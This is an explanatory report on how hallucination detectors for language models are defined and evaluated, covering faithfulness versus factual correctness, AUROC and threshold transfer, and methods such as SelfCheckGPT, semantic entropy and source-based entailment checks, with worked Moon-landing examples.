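# Evaluating hallucination detectors across summarisation, coherence scoring and other tasks

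## What counts as a hallucination, and how a detector is scored

A hallucination detector is a program that scores how likely a language model's text is to contain made-up or unsupported content. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Their false sentences are as fluent as their true ones, so readers get little warning from the prose. An operator can withhold the answers with the worst scores, have a person check them, or look up better evidence before replying.

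There are many hallucination detectors. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 scores of just one broad type, which measures how unsure a model is of its answer. Researchers usually test such scores on short question answering, where the model replies in a few words, as Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) noted in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*. But people also want detectors for summaries, dialogue and code, and some want to use the same score to judge whether a text is coherent. Whether one detector can do all of this depends on what "hallucination" covers, which papers often leave vague, and on what the usual accuracy figures measure.

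*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. In machine translation, it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. In summarisation, it meant any passage that the input document didn't support. The term is now used loosely for anything fluent and false. The paper gives an example where these definitions conflict. A model receives a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but a researcher who works on open questions might not, because it is true.

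### One news paragraph and four summaries

Take a news paragraph, invented for the purpose, about a real event, the first Moon landing in July 1969:

> Two American astronauts landed on the Moon on Sunday. They walked on the surface for about two and a half hours and collected rock samples. On Monday they lifted off and rejoined a third astronaut, who had stayed in orbit.

And four summaries of it:

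- **Plain:** "Two American astronauts landed on the Moon on Sunday, collected rocks and rejoined a colleague in orbit on Monday."
- **Named:** "Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on Sunday, collected rocks and rejoined a colleague in orbit on Monday."
- **Ten-hour:** "Two American astronauts landed on the Moon on Sunday, walked there for ten hours and rejoined a colleague in orbit on Monday."
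- **Jumbled:** "On Monday they rejoined a third astronaut in orbit. They also collected rock samples. Two American astronauts landed on the Moon on Sunday."

A summary is *faithful* if the source text supports every claim in it. It is *factually correct* if its claims are true, whether or not the source text contains them. *Coherence* is how well the sentences fit together and follow from one another, regardless of whether they are true.

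| Summary | Faithful | Factually correct | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | yes | yes | yes |
| Named | no | yes | yes |
| Ten-hour | no | no | yes |
| Jumbled | yes | yes | no |

The names Armstrong and Aldrin are correct, but the paragraph doesn't support them. The ten-hour walk is both false and unsupported. The paragraph supports everything in the jumbled summary, but the summary is still bad because it opens with a "they" that refers to nobody and puts the landing last.

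The table leaves out summaries that are faithful but false, which can occur when the source is wrong. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an article that misstates the title of the album *1989* as "1988". A summary that repeats the error is faithful to the article, and correcting the error would make it unfaithful.

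Coherence can't be fully separated from the other two properties. If the word "there" were added to the second sentence of the jumbled summary ("They also collected rock samples there"), a reader would think the rocks came from orbit, a new and false claim caused by bad ordering. Definitions of hallucination also overlap with incoherence. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, counts a break in the logic within an answer as a failure of faithfulness. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adopted the standard definition, text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", in which "nonsensical" can cover a wide range of faults.

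An early human study shows how much the choice between faithfulness and factual correctness matters. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) collected one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles from four systems, along with the sentence that BBC journalists had written to introduce each article. Three trained annotators read every summary, with strict instructions to mark unsupported content and ignore the summary's quality. All three agreed on at least one unsupported word in 73 to 79% of the systems' summaries and in 77% of the journalists' sentences.

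The journalists presumably knew the story and added background, as the named summary does, rather than making things up. In a second round, the annotators checked the systems' unfaithful summaries against Wikipedia and Google Search. Counting true additions as acceptable raised the best system's share of acceptable summaries only from 26.9% to 34.7%. Those systems predate ChatGPT, and their error rates are of historical interest. The journalists' 77% is still relevant because it comes from the definition and not from any model, so a detector that scored perfectly on faithfulness would flag about three quarters of the journalists' summaries.

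Whether unsupported content should count as a hallucination depends on what the text is for. Maynez and colleagues argued that additions to a summary are fine if they are true and improve it. Ji and colleagues found that researchers tolerate very little unsupported content in summaries but more in dialogue, where a reply also has to keep the user interested.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

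Researchers often divide unfaithful content into two types. Ji and colleagues call a hallucination *intrinsic* if it contradicts the source and *extrinsic* if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. The ten-hour walk is intrinsic, because the paragraph gives two and a half hours. Armstrong's name is extrinsic but true. If a summary added that the astronauts found fossils, that claim would be extrinsic and false, and a detector that looks only for contradictions would miss it.

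The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" now have a second meaning. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) wanted definitions for models that often write with no source document, so they redefined "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the model's training data and "intrinsic" as inconsistent with the input. Agnimo and colleagues follow them and count anything the supplied text fails to support as intrinsic, so the category of Armstrong's name depends on which paper's definitions are used.

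Bang and colleagues also distinguish hallucination from factual error. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and answers Tokyo. After the 2024 Paris games that answer is out of date, but under their definition it is not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. This definition is reasonable for developers who want to know what went wrong in training, but it is less useful to users who want a correct answer.

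Liu and colleagues do not expect the field to settle on one meaning of "hallucination". They ask each study to state what it takes as the truth (a document, a database, the world), how much of that the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. They also allow a third verdict, "unknown", for claims that the chosen reference cannot settle, and they do not automatically count those as hallucinations. Maynez and colleagues, by contrast, count any unsupported content as a hallucination. This report uses the word loosely for content that is false or that its source does not support, and it matters which of the two each study's labels record. "Intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are used in their older sense, for content that contradicts the source and content that goes beyond it.

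### What a detector has to go on

Detectors draw on four kinds of evidence:

- **Other samples.** The operator puts the same prompt to the model several times and checks how far the answers agree, on the theory that invented details change from one attempt to the next.
- **A source text.** The detector compares the output with a document, often by way of an entailment model, which is a model trained to tell whether one text supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another.
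- **Token probabilities.** While writing, the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word), and low probabilities may betray a guess.
- **Internal states.** A small classifier called a probe learns to recognise hallucination from the numbers that pass between the layers of the model as it writes.

Not everyone can get at all four. A company that rents a model over the internet may see only its text. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, accordingly sort detectors into black-box ones, which need only text, gray-box ones, which also need token probabilities, and white-box ones, which need internal states. (Agnimo and colleagues call the last two groups "white-box" together. The three-way split is the more useful one and applies from here on.)

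The evidence a detector uses suggests which property it can measure. A detector that compares the output with the Moon paragraph can flag Armstrong's name as unsupported. One that relies on token probabilities would probably miss it, because a model that has learned the history will give the name a high probability.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

To test a detector, researchers need outputs labelled as hallucinated or sound. Who or what should decide the labels is contested, but suppose for now that they are correct, and that a detector has scored six outputs.

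| Label | Scores |
|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 |
| Sound | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 |

To act on the scores, the operator picks a threshold and flags every output above it. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the outputs that scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that really are hallucinated, here 2 of 3. *Recall* is the share of hallucinated outputs that the detector flags, also 2 of 3. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 adds the hallucinated output at 0.4, which raises precision to 3 of 4 and recall to 3 of 3.

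*F1* combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That gives 0.67 at the higher threshold and 0.86 at the lower. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. If 5% of outputs are hallucinated, a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05. The ordinary average of those is 0.53, while F1 is under 0.10.

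All three figures belong to a particular threshold. *AUROC* does away with the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated output scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so it can be worked out by comparing every hallucinated output with every sound one. With three of each there are nine pairs:

- 0.9 is higher than 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2: three pairs in the right order.
- 0.6 is higher than 0.3 and 0.2 but lower than 0.7: two pairs.
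- 0.4 is likewise higher than 0.3 and 0.2 only: two pairs.

Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. Some papers multiply the score by 100. AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This curve plots recall against the share of sound outputs wrongly flagged, as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom, and the area under it equals the score computed from pairs.

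AUROC is the standard metric in this field. Li and colleagues use it as their main measure, and *TRUE* (2022), a study of methods for checking text against a source, recommends it over correlations because it is easier to interpret.

But a detector's AUROC depends on the labels, even when its scores stay the same. A detector might compare the earlier Moon summaries with the paragraph and score the plain one 0.1, the jumbled one 0.2, the ten-hour one 0.7 and the named one 0.8. If the labels record faithfulness, the named and ten-hour summaries are the bad ones, both score above the other two, and the AUROC is 1. If the labels record factual correctness, only the ten-hour summary is bad. It scores above two of the three good summaries, so the AUROC is 0.67. If the labels record coherence, only the jumbled summary is bad, and the AUROC is 0.33, which is worse than guessing.

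### Why AUROC is silent about thresholds

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) stress in *The curious case of the test set AUROC* that two sets of scores can have very different distributions and exactly the same AUROC, because any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the whole curve unchanged.

Suppose the six scores above came from question answering, and that the same detector's scores are half as large on summaries. The hallucinated outputs now score 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20, and the sound ones 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. The AUROC is still 7/9, but an operator who keeps the threshold of 0.5 now flags nothing, and recall falls from two thirds to zero. A threshold of 0.25 would restore the original results, but the operator needs labelled summaries to find that out.

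Bakman and colleagues measured the size of this effect for 19 uncertainty scores. For every target recall between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.001, they picked the threshold that met the target on 500 calibration examples. They then applied it to 1,000 test questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and recorded how far the actual recall was from the target. When the calibration examples also came from TriviaQA, most methods missed the target by less than 0.05 on average with the model Llama-3-8B. When they came from GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, the average miss for a method based on the model's attention patterns rose from 0.027 to 0.261. An operator who wanted to catch 80% of hallucinations might then catch barely more than half. The average miss for semantic entropy, which measures how far sampled answers differ in meaning, rose only from 0.035 to 0.073. A threshold can therefore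 still work after a change of task, but AUROC can't be used to predict which methods' thresholds will.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that AUROC also does not measure calibration, that is, whether about 80% of outputs with a score of 0.8 are hallucinated. A user who wants to read the score as a probability needs to test calibration separately.

A detector's precision, the share of its flagged outputs that are actually hallucinated, can fall sharply on tasks where hallucinations are rarer, even if the threshold stays the same. For example, a detector might catch 90% of hallucinated outputs and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones on every task. If 500 of 1,000 outputs are hallucinated, it flags 450 hallucinated outputs and 50 sound ones, so its precision is 90%. If only 50 of the 1,000 are hallucinated, it flags 45 hallucinated outputs and 95 sound ones, so its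 precision is 32%.

### Three meanings of "one method"

A claim that one method works on many tasks can mean quite different things, depending on what stays fixed when the task changes.

In the loosest meaning, only the training recipe stays fixed. Researchers train a probe on labelled trivia answers, then train a new probe in the same way on labelled summaries, and report both results under one name. Benchmarks often allow this. Li and colleagues, for instance, divide each of their 17 datasets into training, validation and test parts, so that a trainable detector can learn from some summaries before it is tested on others. The results are useful almost exclusively to teams with labelled summaries, who can use them to judge whether the recipe is worth their time.

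Under a stricter meaning, the detector is trained once and the same weights score every task. Computing AUROC separately for each task tests this. *TRUE* uses this format, with 11 datasets that span summarisation, dialogue, paraphrasing and fact checking. *WeCheck* (2022) evaluates a trained checker on most of these datasets and notes that AUROC needs no decision threshold.

The strictest meaning keeps both the *weights and the threshold* fixed, as when someone installs a detector and never adjusts it. The detector with the halved scores passes the fixed-weights test with an unchanged AUROC but fails this one completely. *MiniCheck* (2024), a study of models that check claims against documents, deliberately adopts the strict version. It sets the threshold at the midpoint of the score range for every dataset, whereas much earlier work tuned a threshold for each one. Tuning gave qualitatively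 similar results, because most of these checkers return scores close to one end of the range or the other, so small shifts of the threshold change few verdicts. This is slightly at odds with the findings of Bakman and colleagues, but the two studies looked at different things, and many uncertainty scores lack the natural midpoint that a trained checker has.

A trained detector *transfers* if it works on a task other than the one it was trained, tuned or designed on. Only tests that keep its weights fixed can show this, whether or not they also fix the threshold. Methods that involve no training for the task, such as comparing sampled answers, have no weights to refit, so tests need to check only whether their ranking and their threshold each hold up on the new task.

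### Two senses of "consistency"

The word "consistency" also causes confusion, because papers may well use it alone for two of the things readers most need to keep apart. Li and colleagues use "sample-consistency" to mean that several answers from one model agree with each other, while *TRUE* uses "factual consistency" to mean that a text agrees with its source.

Agreement between a model's samples doesn't reliably show whether they are correct. A model that has learned a false date will repeat it in every sample, so its answers will all agree but be wrong. Five summaries of the Moon paragraph might each pick out different details and overlap very little, yet all be faithful. This second problem is a particular concern when researchers apply a method built for one-word answers to longer text, where there are many good ways to respond.

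In the rest of this report, *sample agreement* means agreement between a model's own answers, and *faithfulness* means agreement with a given text, even where the original papers call it "factual consistency". *Coherence* means whether the sentences of a text fit together.

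## Agreement between sampled answers in SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

Researchers often compare newer detectors with SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, which both rely on agreement between sampled answers. Both assume that a model's answers agree when it has learned a fact and vary when it is making one up. This assumption is reasonable for short factual answers but weaker for summaries.

### How SelfCheckGPT compares a sentence with other samples

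*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates the assumption with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability, because its training data covers Messi well. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the model picks one more or less at random and may well pick another next time.

The method has three steps:

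1. The operator puts a prompt to the model and keeps the main answer. Manakul and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, to 0.
2. The operator puts the same prompt to the model several more times at a higher temperature. Manakul and colleagues drew 20 samples at a temperature of 1.
3. A program compares each sentence of the main answer with every sample. The score is near 0 if the samples agree with the sentence and near 1 if they don't. Averaging over the sentences gives a score for the whole passage.

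The five variants of SelfCheckGPT differ only in how they make the comparison:

- The BERTScore variant finds the most similar sentence in each sample, using numerical representations of the words. Low average similarity gives a high score.
- The question-answering variant writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence. A separate system answers them from the main answer and then from each sample, and the score reflects how often the two disagree.
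- The n-gram variant counts words across the samples and the main answer. Its best version scores a sentence by its rarest word. *SelfCheck-Eval* later extended this idea by counting words of nearly the same meaning together.
- The entailment variant uses an entailment model to estimate how strongly each sample contradicts the sentence.
- The prompt variant asks a judge model, a language model prompted to grade text, whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is the average.

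In the entailment variant, the entailment model reads a sample Sₙ followed by the sentence r. It produces a raw score for each of its three verdicts, and the formula uses two of them, z_e for entailment and z_c for contradiction:

P(contradict | r, Sₙ) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

The sentence's final score is the average over all N samples:

S(r) = (1/N) × Σₙ P(contradict | r, Sₙ)

If three samples gave contradiction probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the sentence would score 0.6.

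The formula leaves out the third verdict, "neutral". Suppose a sentence states where someone went to university, and a sample never mentions education. The right verdict is neutral, but the formula compares only the other two scores, so the result could be almost anything between 0 and 1. The prompt variant is more predictable in this case. A sample that doesn't mention the university doesn't support the sentence, so the judge model should answer "no", which counts as evidence of hallucination. These differences matter little if every sample covers the same facts.

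### The test on GPT-3 biographies

Manakul and colleagues found no standard dataset of labelled hallucinations, so they made one. They drew 238 subjects at random from the longest fifth of articles in WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies, to avoid very obscure subjects. GPT-3 then wrote a Wikipedia-style passage about each subject from the name alone. Because it had no source text, the labels record factual correctness rather than faithfulness.

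Annotators labelled 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences as wholly made up ("major inaccurate"), 33.1% as partly wrong ("minor inaccurate") and 27.0% as accurate. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, and the harsher label was used where they disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.60 for the three labels and 0.75 when the two kinds of inaccuracy were combined.

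The study reports AUC-PR, the area under the curve of precision against recall. The AUC-PR of random guessing, unlike its AUROC, depends on how common the target is. Guessing scores 73 out of 100 at finding inaccurate sentences because 73% of the sentences are inaccurate. The last column below gives the correlation between a method's passage scores and human scores, also multiplied by 100.

| Method | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation on passages |
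|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| BERTScore variant | 82.0 | 44.2 | 58.2 |
| Question-answering variant | 84.3 | 48.1 | 61.1 |
| N-gram variant (rarest word) | 85.6 | 58.5 | 64.7 |
| Entailment variant | 92.5 | 66.1 | 74.1 |
| Prompt variant | 93.4 | 67.1 | 78.3 |

The entailment and prompt variants were clearly the best. The other three variants had less of an advantage over token probabilities. Scoring each sentence by its least likely token reached 87.5 on inaccurate sentences, more than any of those three.

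Manakul and colleagues also replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, to see how much a true source would help. The prompt variant hardly improved at finding inaccurate sentences (93.6). But its score rose from 53.2 to 65.3 on the harder task of finding wholly made-up sentences in passages that were not entirely made up, where guessing scores 29.7. Samples were therefore a good substitute for a source when whole passages were made up, but a poorer one when passages mixed true and false sentences.

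The paper states three limits. Nearly all the passages are about people, and places or objects might behave differently. A single sentence can mix true and false claims, which a sentence score can't separate. The prompt variant also takes a lot of compute, because with about eight sentences per passage and 20 samples, it needs some 160 judge queries for each passage. Fewer samples would do, since four gave a correlation of 76.5, compared with 78.3 for 20.

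### How semantic entropy groups answers by meaning

Two sampled answers can mean the same thing but share few words. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". A score that treats these as three different answers will show uncertainty where there is none. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are.

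Semantic entropy is meant to detect only some hallucinations, which Farquhar and colleagues call *confabulations*. These are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when a model was asked the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib several times, it sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

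The operator draws ten answers at a temperature of 1. A program takes them one at a time and uses an entailment model to compare each with the first member of every existing group. The answer joins a group if the two entail each other, given the question. Otherwise it starts a new group. Entailment must run in both directions because a detailed answer entails a vague one but not the reverse. The score is the entropy over the groups:

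SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability of group c. The standard version calculates it from the token probabilities of the answers in that group. A *discrete* version uses the group's share of the samples instead, so it works as a black-box detector. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well.

Suppose the question is how long the first two people on the Moon walked on its surface. Of ten answers, seven say two and a half hours in various wordings, two say ten hours and one says forty minutes. The discrete version gives:

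SE = −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

If all ten answers formed one group, the entropy would be 0. If each formed its own group, it would be ln 10, or 2.30, the maximum for ten samples.

SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of a particular answer, whereas semantic entropy scores the question. In this example, the semantic entropy is 0.80 whether the answer shown to the user says two and a half hours or forty minutes.

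### Results on questions and biographies

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five question-answering datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology and medicine, Google searches and simple arithmetic problems. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and used GPT-4 to check whether each answer matched the reference. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Entropy without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and a probe trained on labelled answers scored 0.687.

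The 0.790 score covers every kind of wrong answer, including errors that the model makes consistently, so it probably understates how well the method detects confabulations alone. But the test was very different from summarisation. Some of the datasets supply a passage that contains the answer, and Farquhar and colleagues withheld it because models given the passage made too few mistakes to study. The test therefore measures what models can recall, whereas a model writing a summary always has the source text in its input.

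Grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The entailment check put these answers in separate groups, so the method wrongly reported a confabulation.

For longer text, the team had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They extracted 150 claims from these biographies and found 45 to be false. Regenerating each sentence and comparing the versions would not have worked, because a new sentence often covers a different part of the person's life, such as family in one sample and profession in the next. Such variation shows only that the model could have ordered the facts differently.

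Farquhar and colleagues' solution was to ask about one claim at a time. A language model splits the biography into claims and, for each claim, writes six questions that the claim might answer. The original model answers every question three times. The program computes the entropy of those three answers together with the original claim, then averages over the six questions. This had a higher AUROC than either of two baselines that ask GPT-4, in some form, whether the claim is true. But when the most doubtful 20% of claims were discarded, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with one of the baselines. The test included only 45 false claims, and the method needs 18 new answers for every claim. They report that its main source of error is the way the questions are written.

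### Ten faithful summaries with the maximum entropy

Resampled summaries have the same problem as resampled biographies, because two good ones may pick out different facts. The Moon paragraph contains at least five facts:

- The astronauts landed on Sunday.
- They walked on the surface for about two and a half hours.
- They collected rock samples.
- They lifted off on Monday.
- They rejoined a third astronaut in orbit.

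Suppose ten sampled summaries each include a different three of the paragraph's five facts, which covers all ten possible combinations. In any two of them, each summary contains a fact that the other lacks, so neither entails the other. The ten summaries therefore form ten groups and get the maximum entropy, although the paragraph supports every fact in them.

Now suppose the model misreads the paragraph, and all ten samples say that three astronauts landed on the Moon on Sunday. They form one group, so the entropy is 0.

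| Ten samples | Groups | Semantic entropy | Correct or faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about the length of the walk | 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 | seven |
| Summaries that choose different facts | ten of 1 | 2.30 | all |
| Summaries that repeat one misreading | one of 10 | 0 | none |

An operator who flags high entropy would flag the faithful summaries and pass the unfaithful ones. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, divides the discrete entropy by its maximum to give scores from 0 to 1, and treats low values as a sign of factual grounding. On that scale, the misreading gets 0, the best possible score, and the faithful summaries get 1.

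SelfCheckGPT's scores would depend on how the summaries divide facts into sentences. With one of the ten faithful summaries as the main answer, the other nine serve as samples. If each fact has its own sentence, five of the nine samples support any given sentence and four don't mention its fact, so the prompt variant should give it 4/9, or 0.44. If all three facts share one sentence, no sample supports the whole sentence, and the score is 1. The repeated misreading scores 0 in both cases.

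Real samples are less extreme than this, but they vary more in summarisation than in question answering. In *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation*, Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi (2025) drew ten samples per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, for 500 reading-comprehension questions and 500 BBC articles. With ordinary sampling, the answers formed 1.86 groups on average and the one-sentence summaries 4.04. Mean semantic entropy was 0.41 for the answers and 1.01 for the summaries.

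The extra spread didn't come with a loss of faithfulness. An entailment model scored how well the articles supported the summaries and the passages supported the answers, from 0 (contradicted) to 2 (entailed). Summaries averaged 1.84 and answers 1.50. This was a student project, and an entailment model is an imperfect judge of whether a long article supports a sentence. Still, an entropy threshold set on questions would probably raise many false alarms if it were kept for summaries.

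If nearly every sample formed its own group, every document would get about the same score, and a new threshold would not help. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) points out this flaw and shows that it worsens as answers get longer. On one question-answering dataset, the rank correlation between the average length of a model's answers and the number of groups was 0.83. The paper's alternative drops the groups and measures the similarity of each pair of answers, giving most weight to an answer's closest neighbours.

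They tested the new method with the small model Phi-3-mini on BBC summaries and email subject lines. They measured the prediction rejection ratio, which is how much the average quality of outputs improves as the most uncertain ones are removed (0 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When quality was measured by word overlap with a reference summary, discrete semantic entropy scored 0.14 and the new method scored 0.26. When it was measured by BERTScore similarity to the reference, the scores were 0.37 and 0.64. Both quality measures are based on resemblance to a human-written text, so the gain might not carry over to faithfulness. Graded similarity also only reduces the problem, because ten summaries that include different facts are still less alike than ten that repeat the same mistake.

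The question-based version of semantic entropy seems a better fit. A model given the paragraph should answer "Sunday" every time it is asked which day the astronauts landed, whichever facts its summaries included. Farquhar and colleagues expect that adapting their method would bring similar advances in summarisation, but they didn't test this. Asking about one fact at a time also wouldn't detect the repeated misreading.

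### Errors that a model repeats with confidence

Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy does not cover errors a model makes consistently. This limitation matters more if such errors are common.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted self-consistent errors, which they defined as cases where a model's main answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

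Tan and colleagues then used four models to measure how well detectors separate each type of error from correct answers. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about as good as guessing or worse. This follows almost from the definition, because a self-consistent error has an entropy near 0 and no correct answer can score lower than 0. Some correct answers vary a little between samples, so semantic entropy rates them as more likely to be wrong than the self-consistent errors.

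Other detectors also did worse on self-consistent errors, though the drop was smaller. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored 0.75 to 0.86. Using a second model improved detection, because models seldom share these errors. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. When Tan and colleagues added a probe on a second model's internal states, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

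Shortcuts in the training data may be one cause. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented profiles of 20,000 people and controlled how strongly a surname predicted facts such as a birthplace. They trained small models on some of the profiles and tested detectors on the rest. As the link between surnames and facts grew stronger, the models guessed from the surname with more confidence, and every detector got worse, including probes and scores based on token probabilities.

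Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in larger models, including GPT-5, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They sorted the questions by how often the names in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. When the names often appeared together, the models reported higher confidence and gave the same answer more often across ten attempts. On the two open models that allowed a full test, most detectors did little better than guessing for questions with the most strongly associated names.

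Both studies used short factual questions, so they don't show how often a model misreads a document in the same way every time. In summarisation, agreement between samples also doesn't show whether a claim came from the document or from the model's training. For example, a model that has learned the history of the Moon landing might name Neil Armstrong in all ten summaries of the Moon paragraph, even though the paragraph doesn't support the name.

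### Rephrasing the question

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that many successors to semantic entropy refine the measurement but still count how often one model's samples express each meaning. To catch an error that the model repeats across samples, a detector has to vary something other than the random seed.

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) checks an answer by varying both the question and the model. When asked whether 3691 is a prime number, a model said no in every sample, usually adding that 7 and 13 divide it. When asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, the same model correctly said yes. SAC3 has a language model write ten rephrasings of the question and discards any that change its meaning. The target model answers each remaining version, and a second model can optionally answer them too. A judge model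 then compares each question-answer pair with the original pair, because "no" to one wording can mean the same as "yes" to another. The score is the share of pairs that don't match the original.

Zhang and colleagues tested rephrasing with GPT-3.5 on four sets of questions. For questions about whether a number is prime, rephrasing raised the AUROC from 0.66 with ordinary resampling to 0.99. For questions about whether a US state ever had a senator from a given college, it raised the AUROC from 0.56 to above 0.99. These two results probably overstate how well the method works. The correct answer is always "yes" in the first set and always "no" in the second, and the researchers wrote the false answers themselves. A rephrasing that only pushed the model towards "yes" in the first set and "no" in the second would score just as well.

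The other two sets are more realistic. Each has 250 open questions, with answers from GPT-3.5 that people labelled. Rephrasing the questions raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81 on HotpotQA, where questions require several facts, and from 0.71 to 0.77 on questions from Google searches. Having a second model, Guanaco-33B, answer the rephrased questions instead gave 0.88 on HotpotQA but only 0.73 on the Google questions. A second model helps only if it can answer the questions, and the second models often declined to answer the ones about senators.

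Zhang and colleagues tested only question answering and say that dialogue needs further work. Rephrasing seems unlikely to help with summaries, because ten wordings of "summarise this article" are all the same open-ended request and would probably increase the harmless variation between faithful summaries.

### Checking key facts

Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, return to the idea of asking about one fact at a time, but with far fewer queries. Their method, ConFactCheck, works as follows:

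1. A tagging program picks out the key facts in each sentence, such as names, dates and numbers.
2. A small language model writes one question for each fact.
3. The model under test, or another one, answers each question once at a low temperature.
4. A judge model checks whether the new answer matches the original fact. A mismatch marks the fact as hallucinated.
5. For facts that match, a statistical test looks at the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. If they are close to equal, the model was nearly guessing, and the method marks the fact as hallucinated after all.

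In the paper's example, a model writes that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked for the years, it answers 1978, 1986 and 2022. The method flags only the dates, which gives the user more information than a score for the whole sentence would. The last step needs token probabilities, so the full method is a gray-box detector.

Gupta and colleagues compared ConFactCheck with SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant on three question-answering datasets and the GPT-3 biographies, using one Llama and one Qwen model. By AUC-PR, ConFactCheck did better in three of the eight comparisons, tied in one and did worse in four. Its advantage is efficiency. On the Google search questions, it needed about four model calls per answer instead of 20, and with the Llama model it took 9.5 seconds instead of 13.4. Surprisingly, ConFactCheck worked almost as well when its questions were about randomly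 chosen words as when they were about names and numbers.

GPT-3 wrote the biographies from a name alone, so they are not a summarisation task that tests faithfulness to the input, although the paper describes them that way. On these passages, the longest texts in the comparison, ConFactCheck did worse than SelfCheckGPT with both models (0.86 against 0.92, and 0.85 against 0.90). To use ConFactCheck on real summaries, an operator would have to show the model the document along with each question. Otherwise the model would answer from memory, and the check would accept Armstrong's name.

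## Comparing text with its source on the three HaluEval tasks

A detector has to compare the text with its source to catch an unsupported addition that appears in every sample. Most detectors that do this use an entailment model, which semantic entropy also uses to compare samples with each other.

The two texts that the model compares are the *premise* and the *hypothesis*. An operator supplies the source as the premise and the output, or one sentence of it, as the hypothesis. The model gives a probability for each of its three verdicts, and the score is:

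hallucination score = 1 − P(entailment)

With the Moon paragraph as the premise, "They walked on the Moon for ten hours" should be labelled a contradiction and "Neil Armstrong landed on the Moon on Sunday" should be labelled neutral. Both sentences get a high score, so the detector measures faithfulness.

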